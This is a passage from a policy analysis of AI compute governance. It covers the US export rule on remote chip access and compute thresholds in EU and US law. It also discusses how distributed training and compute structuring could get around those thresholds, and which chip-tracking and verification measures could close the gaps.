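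The limit applies to the compute that restricted companies can use, and the size of the data centre doesn't matter. An operator with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this section if its Chinese customers can use only 500 of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
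| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Whether Nvidia's newest rack exceeds the limit depends on the precision used to rate it. Its 72 Rubin chips add up to about 10.1 million TPP at the 8-bit rate, which is under the limit. If the 4-bit rate counts in full, they add up to 14.4 million, which puts a single rack over the limit.

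These are small amounts of hardware. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 758 H100s need about one megawatt. BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above ten megawatts. Satellite images will not reveal a one-megawatt tenant, so BIS has to rely on what companies know and report about their customers.

But 757 chips are still enough for useful training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that speed, a company just under the limit could repeat the run in about five months. Without a licence, companies therefore can't train frontier models on rented chips, but they can still train a model that would have been strong in late 2024.

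The limit also doesn't account for how long the chips are available. A company that has 700 H100s around the clock gets 16,800 chip-hours a day and stays under the limit, while a company with access to 2,000 H100s for one hour a day gets 2,000 chip-hours and is well over it.

BIS says that an older control, section 744.23, also applies. It reads this section as requiring a licence if a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's total compute. A site that rents all of its 400 H100s to one Chinese company would fall under this control, even though it is below 12 million TPP.

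### Who counts as a restricted customer

A company counts as restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 countries on the list, while the *National Law Review* gives the total as 22. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

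The rule also covers compute that someone else uses on a restricted company's behalf. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which extends the requirement to customers who train AI models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or provide models to one. A European developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its model in China could therefore bring its compute provider under the rule. It is unclear how much of the developer's compute should count, especially if a Chinese customer sends only a small share of the requests.

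The wording of section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, as the *National Law Review* points out. The section regulates exports and transfers in foreign countries.

### When data centres are "linked"

The 12 million limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them.

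The "and" in this definition suggests that sites have to do all three things to count as linked. Katten's summary of the rule has "or" instead, which would cover many more sites.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) at one site, and the operator keeps copies of the company's data at another site with 500 more. The sites replicate data but do not share computing or move jobs between them, so they are not linked under the quoted wording. Even under Katten's version, the total should include only chips the company can use. The answer is less clear if the operator promises to run the company's jobs at the backup site whenever the main one fails. BIS could then count all 1,000 chips (15.8 million TPP), although the company never uses more than 500 at a time.

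Sites that share workloads are easier to classify. If one scheduler can send a company's jobs to 400 H100s at each of two sites, and copies the company's data to both, the sites are linked and the company has access to 12.7 million TPP. They count as linked at any connection speed, even one too slow to train a large model across both sites, because the definition describes how cloud companies manage their data centres and has little to do with the technical idea of a cluster.

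The rule's wording fits low-communication training less well. DiLoCo's periodic exchanges are a kind of replication, but each site has a fixed share of the work, so there is no workload balancing. A company could therefore argue that its sites are separate. Given the rule's purpose, BIS would have the better argument that they act as a unified whole, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

Now suppose the Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It has 2,000 chips and 31.7 million TPP in all, but no operator provides more than 6.3 million. The operators share nothing with each other, so their sites do not look like linked data centres. If the company then connects the chips itself and trains one model across them, the operators may never find out. The definition stops an operator from dividing a customer's chips among its own sites, but it does not clearly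 cover a customer that splits its order among several operators.

The largest decentralised training run so far, Covenant-72B, would have fallen below the limit even under a rule that added up the computing power of unrelated operators. It had up to 20 participants at a time. With the minimum of eight B200s each, they had a total of 5.8 million TPP, less than half the limit.

A similar doubt arises when several restricted customers use one site. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator, neither exceeds the limit, but their combined 800 chips would. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule is unclear on whether the operator must add the two together. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will add them.

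### What suppliers and operators have to know and report

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The November rule also requires a supplier to find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

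The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips and requires a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, with no exception for American operators abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

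Operators cannot avoid the export rules by putting American chips into foreign-made servers. The rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but a company that knows of the forbidden use cannot use that exemption here.

Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate that this period ends on 17 February 2027. A pending application does not meet the deadline, and BIS decides each case individually. The transition provision refers to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of compute, a term the rule does not define. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million limit.

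The rule excludes compute that a restricted company uses only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images or other content does not qualify. Online shops and video platforms run recommender systems on large numbers of accelerators. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the exclusion is hard to police because the same chips could also train a language model. The exclusion may also be temporary. According to Katten, the preamble says operators that serve recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, while the rule's text contains no such deadline.

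A separate provision against smuggling requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

Companies with American headquarters need no licence for the five countries if their suppliers report each month. The reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). Over time, they should give BIS a much better record of chips in the five countries than sales estimates can. BIS would still learn little from them about later tenants, since they record deliveries.

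### The case for the rule, and the objections

The main argument for the rule is that a company gets the same computing power from renting a chip as from buying it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips when the US restricted sales to China, and the *National Law Review* links this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. The engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia used about 300 servers, and no chip entered China. If those servers held H100s, they had about 38 million TPP, three times the new limit. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

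For the US, renting has one advantage over selling. An operator can cut off a tenant or record its use, but a chip that has reached China is hard to recover. A government worried about Chinese AI might therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent. Current policy does not reflect this difference very well, since BIS may now approve sales of H200s to China while requiring a licence for 758 of them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so its decisions could still favour one over the other.

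Critics also doubt that BIS has the legal authority. In 2009 it told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it repeated this in 2014. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

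BIS can reply that the rule regulates hardware, not the cloud service itself. Export law has long attached conditions to how a buyer may use a sensitive product. This works well for a new shipment, when the supplier can refuse to sell. It works less well for chips already in a data centre, where calling a change of tenant a "transfer" stretches the word, because the operator, machines and building stay the same. The 90-day deadline has a further weakness because, according to WilmerHale, the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

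BIS has an even weaker case for saying that its 2023 rule has always covered data centres whose main user is a restricted company. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Yet in May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of possible military use. BIS would have had little reason to call this a warning sign if most such rentals already needed a licence.

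Compliance will be expensive because operators have to know who owns their customers, what those customers do with the compute and whether they work for someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect some operators to renegotiate their contracts with customers, and some of those customers to renegotiate with their own customers. The compute each customer uses is also hard to measure. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers share machines and that their jobs may move between connected sites. A company that rents whole servers has a definite number of chips, while one that pays by the token uses a small and changing share of many chips.

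The limit spares operators whose restricted customers are small. The cost will probably fall hardest on operators that sell through resellers. A restricted company could also hide most easily among a reseller's customers, so a cheaper rule would be much less useful.

Chinese customers could also turn to other suppliers. Huawei planned to start renting Ascend 950 clusters outside China on 30 November, less than two weeks after the rule took effect. An Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so it would take about 1,500 of them to replace compute at the 12 million limit, or 0.2% of Huawei's production target for 2026. Replacing a whole data centre like the one in Johor Bahru would take far more chips than Huawei can spare while it cannot meet demand in China.

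Other foreign chips offer only a limited way around the controls. BIS has kept its rule that advanced chips made abroad with American technology stay under US control, and in May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" export law. For the next year or two, a Chinese company that wants to rent more than 758 H100s without a licence can more easily divide the order among unrelated operators or rent the chips inside the United States.

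## Thresholds for training runs and clusters

The November export rule counts the hardware that a restricted company can use, whatever the company does with it. Most AI safety laws instead look at the model and set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which its developer has legal duties. The US executive order of October 2023 set one threshold for training compute and another for the capacity of a cluster. Spreading a training run over several sites affects the two thresholds differently.

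### Laws that count a model's training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also decide that a model trained with less compute poses systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

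California's threshold is ten times as high, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets this threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Developers have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*). The California Legislature's *California SB 53*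 (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and need further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the New York bill had a narrower standard of liability, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

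The thresholds correspond to very different amounts of hardware. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Threshold | FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 29 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| California | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |

The Commission uses the lowest figure as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Covenant-72B passes that test but used only about a twentieth of the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model from the worked case, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over that threshold but under California's.

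Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer checking a model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate private training text, even text the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

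A more important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The compute that trained the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a 30-billion-parameter model is trained on them, which takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The smaller model's total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, although the larger model took 36 times as much to train.

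Totals can also be hard to attribute when one company modifies another's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In our example, a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold.

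None of these totals depends on where the chips are. Under the Commission's formulas, two sites with 8,192 H100s each produce the same total as one site with 16,384. When a developer merges or averages several sets of weights, the Commission counts the compute used to produce all of them, so a developer using low-communication training could not treat the copies at different sites as separate models. Spreading a run across sites can raise the total, because training with infrequent exchanges between sites usually takes more compute to reach the same quality.

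However, the developer's figure becomes harder for anyone else to check. The Commission can demand information, but it depends heavily on what developers record and report. It allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### The cluster definition of 2023

Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

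- its machines stood in a single data centre
- network links of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through other machines
- its theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

About 100,000 H100s would meet the capacity condition at 16-bit precision. But the order did not specify a precision or whether to include the gains from sparsity. At 8 bits, 50,000 H100s would be enough, and counting sparsity would reduce that to 25,000. Meta's Llama 3 cluster of 16,384 H100s fell short on every reading, even though it trained a model well above the EU threshold.

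A cluster just below the limit could still train a very large model, reaching 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The developer would have had to report the model, even though the owner did not have to report the cluster. Owners had to report clusters above the limit even if they used them only for inference.

The single data centre condition excluded training across multiple sites. An owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would have had 120,000 in all, but neither site would have reached the limit at 16 bits, however fast the connection between them. The definition also left unclear whether neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as a single data centre. Meta and Google have both trained models across such buildings.

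The link-speed condition excluded servers with only ordinary internet connections. In 2023 this was a sensible way to separate machines that could train a large model together from those that could not. Meta's network ran at 400 gigabits a second, well above the minimum. But low-communication training has weakened the distinction, since the earlier two-site example needed only 11 gigabits a second between sites.

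The order combined the two kinds of threshold in a separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Commerce Department set its own test, a cloud company would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. A run split between two data centres would have fallen outside the test, however large it was.

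In September 2024, BIS proposed a revised definition, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. It kept the limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, now explicitly without sparsity, and raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second. The quoted wording no longer mentions a single data centre, so it could have covered some linked sites if "data center networking" included long-distance fibre. In the two-site example, the link needed for ordinary data parallelism, about 1,070 gigabits a second, would have met the new minimum speed, but the link needed for the low-communication version would not.

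The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. BIS had already collected this information from developers through a compulsory survey in January 2024. On 20 January 2025, four months after the proposal, Executive Order 14148 revoked the order behind the proposal, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The export rule of November 2026 does add up linked data centres, but it applies only to restricted companies' access and starts at 12 million TPP, less than a hundredth of the revoked order's capacity limit.

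### Dividing a run among providers

Kryś and colleagues worry most about developers who deliberately avoid oversight. They describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run into smaller jobs and gives them to different cloud companies at the same time. The name recalls the practice of splitting a large cash deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

If a developer divided the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run equally among five cloud companies, each would see 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. The developer would still have the same legal duties, and an honest one would add up the five amounts, but no single provider could tell that the model had crossed the threshold. Providers could look for regular traffic to the same outside addresses, but they would have to share information about their customers. The traffic may also be infrequent, as in the INTELLECT-1 run, where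 data exchanges came only once every 38 minutes.

Automatic detection offers limited help. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. Even 95% accuracy would cause many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, software that correctly classified 95% of each kind would wrongly flag about 50 of the other jobs.

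Decentralised training can also make it unclear who must carry out legal duties. Covenant AI organised and released Covenant-72B, so a regulator would know whom to ask. If a network of contributors had no organiser, no one would clearly be responsible for adding up the compute or reporting an incident.

Such a network would also be harder to shut down. Kryś and colleagues compare it with openly published models, which anyone can download. Running those models for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters that a government can find. A network whose participants coordinate directly could keep training or running a model after some of them left. This is still a concern about what such networks might become.

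Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that people overstate the danger. They say only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train frontier models, even if they spread the training across many sites. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Anyone trying to build many data centres in secret would need a lot of money, scarce chips and suitable sites, and would have to lay fibre between the sites. Kryś and colleagues largely agree about the frontier, where they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because these companies can adopt any improvement in decentralised training themselves.

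This reply is stronger on chips than on fibre. Low-communication methods can work without a huge construction project, but they don't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Training a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take some 145,000 H100s for 100 days. Large sites also still suit frontier-scale runs better, because they are simpler to run and have less communication overhead.

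The EU threshold is far below that level. The 2,900 H100s that could reach it in 100 days were less than 0.02% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and far more than a dozen companies could assemble that many. The reassurance about frontier developers is therefore little help to a regulator who wants to find every run above the EU threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it would make the runs above it easier to find but leave more models outside the rules.

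Transformer also warns that Heim and Pilz's argument could weaken if reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training, because it is easier to spread over smaller sites and doesn't require a large cluster.

### What the proposed responses need

A 2026 simulation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, found that some proposed thresholds were vulnerable to distributed training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), published by the institute, recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on the memory and compute of unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) places similar measures in a much stricter system, in which governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all clusters above a certain size into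 monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the limits easier to avoid.

The most direct response is to register smaller clusters, which requires a lower size limit and an authority that can check many more owners. The world's compute, perhaps 41 million H100-equivalents by December 2026, could fill at most 410 clusters of 100,000 chips or 8,200 clusters of 5,000. The real numbers would be lower because many clusters are much larger than the minimum, but the inspection work would still grow quickly. The limit would also have to keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a limit of 5,000 chips would have to drop to about 560 after two years to block the same ability. Eventually, the limit would cover universities and ordinary businesses.

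A limit on memory would restrict the size of the model rather than the speed of training, because each site in a DiLoCo run has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, an unmonitored cluster with 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in two servers of eight H100s each, could train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. Regulators could check the limit against a parts list. But it would also affect companies that only want to run a large model, and it would not stop a dangerous model that is small. Methods that split one model between sites would weaken it further.

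Chip registries record each chip when it leaves the factory and each later change of owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. A registry works best for new chips, which come from very few factories. Adding the millions already sold would be much harder, and smuggled chips may have no reliable records. A registry also doesn't record what each chip is used for.

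Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap, because an employee may know what a developer is training and where. They need legal protection, which SB 53 extends, and somewhere safe to report. Someone who knows about the whole run must also be willing to speak. A technician at one cloud company may see only a fifth of a run, and contributors to an anonymous network may know even less. Still, a large secret project needs skilled people, and Barnett argues that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them.

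### Verification between governments

An agreement between rival governments needs stronger evidence than a company's report to its own regulator. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. These inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering messages from servers at known places. Because signals can't travel faster than the speed of light in fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This would show the chip's general location without revealing the exact site. But each chip has to sign its reply with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

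Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check how the owner uses them. Under Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" scheme, a data centre records its jobs and inspectors verify enough of them to show that the remaining chip-hours could not support a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so if inspectors could account for 80% of its work, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain unexplained. But five such data centres would together have enough unexplained chip-hours for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Because training can be distributed, inspectors therefore have to combine the records of different sites, including sites with different owners.

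Checking the jobs is difficult too. Inspectors could repeat parts of them in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, but building one would be a major task. Chips could instead count their own operations. Ansari describes a proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would have fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. A counter would work wherever the chip was, but it would still need a trustworthy way to link the operations to a particular model. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop fully and another four years to get enough of them into use, so a system started now might take until the early 2030s.

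Governments may also refuse to take part. Barnett points out that a country might keep AI chips in military data centres that it would never open to a rival. Countries expecting a ban could stockpile chips. If neither side trusted the monitoring technology, they might have to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, and so give up the benefits of inference as well as training.

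A more limited technical approach is to let chips communicate at full speed only within a fixed group. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggested a version of this for exports, and Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The idea relies on inference sending far less data than training. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, about the rate reported for DeepSeek-R1, the group would send out roughly one megabyte of text a second. At that speed, sending the 800 GB of gradients for the 400-billion-parameter model would take more than nine days.

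Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would stop ordinary data parallelism across groups. It would be less effective against low-communication training, so regulators would have to set the limit with those methods in mind. It would also be less effective against reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of generating text, which the connection must allow. However, the groups generating text would still have to receive new weights, and a slow connection would make frequent updates difficult.

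Scher and Thiergart think data centres could apply the limit with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had physical access to check that nobody added cables. A stronger version would put a secure processor beside each chip to control which other chips it can communicate with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari notes that all the chip's traffic would have to pass through the device, and that the effect on performance is still unknown.

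A fixed group of chips also limits only how large a training run can become. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could match the training compute used for Covenant-72B in about 108 days with no outside connection.

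## What a compute total says about what AI can do

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's training compute indicates what the model can do. A count of chips is a weaker guide because a developer can use only some of the world's chips, uses most of its share for work other than training the models it releases, and may have better or worse methods than its rivals.

### From installed chips to a finished model

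The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of them. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but Google rents many chips to cloud customers and both companies run large recommender systems. As a first guess, Epoch AI therefore assumes that their leading AI labs used half of what the parent companies owned.

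OpenAI owned almost no AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computing power it used. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that these bills came to about $6.8 billion. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion of this on inference and about $5 billion on research and development (R&D). Only about $500 million of the R&D money went to the final training runs for released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research.

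These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The total is $130 million using all the low values and $1.2 billion using all the high ones, which would still be only about a quarter of the R&D spending.

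Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that the companies published before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is higher than their share of spending. If final runs had twice the utilisation of other R&D work, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of operations.

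### Why compute predicts ability

The case for using training compute as an indicator starts with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute grows. A common form is

loss = E + A / Cᵅ

where C is training compute and E is the error that no amount of training would remove. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to a series of training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable error, whatever the starting point.

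Lower loss matters only if it makes a model better at something useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, giving more weight to the more informative tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, relates ability to compute as

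capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The paper estimates k from families of Llama models that Meta trained with the same methods and data at different sizes. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 on the paper's own scale. After April 2024, the best models improved by 0.69 per year. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in compute was worth about seven months of recent progress.

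Other evidence also links more compute to better performance when methods stay roughly the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in its main training run, did as well as the trend predicted or better. An older Epoch AI analysis found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 12 percentage points to scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

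A single score also hides differences between models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

### GPT-5 and the change in training methods

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, and post-training, the tuning that follows. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

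Researchers then found better ways to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

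OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have required more experiments, more training data for reasoning and more time than OpenAI had, because it was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary, since post-training would soon use enough to add noticeably to the total.

OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A law based only on the compute used in the final training run would still rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

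The same change shows up across the industry. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The speed-up is not certain, because the method in *A Rosetta Stone* also detects a speed-up in 38% of artificial data sets that contain none. But METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, saw a similar change in its own data later in 2024.

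### How fast training methods improve

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance. Barnett takes his range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year from three earlier works. Over two years, that compounds to a reduction of 9-fold to 3,600-fold. Matching Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then take 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the low rate or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the high rate. The high-rate figure is less than a third of what Covenant-72B used.

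One reason for the wide range is that nobody knows exactly how much of past progress came from compute. *A Rosetta Stone* finds that efficiency improved about 6-fold a year, but the result depends on which Llama family supplies k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Improvement per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

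If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement in the best models, so better methods have to explain the rest. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but reports no strong reason to exclude it.

Estimates also differ in what they measure. Some use loss after pre-training, while *A Rosetta Stone* uses benchmark scores, which also reflect gains from post-training and longer reasoning. It leaves out distilled models, whose totals omit the compute of the larger model they learned from.

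A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in their use of compute between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

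Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the basis of current language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute in use in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text.

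By this account, a developer with little compute gained much less from a decade of research than one with a lot. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators who worry that small clusters will soon be able to train dangerous models. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. The experiments also didn't cover distillation, which is especially useful to developers with little compute.

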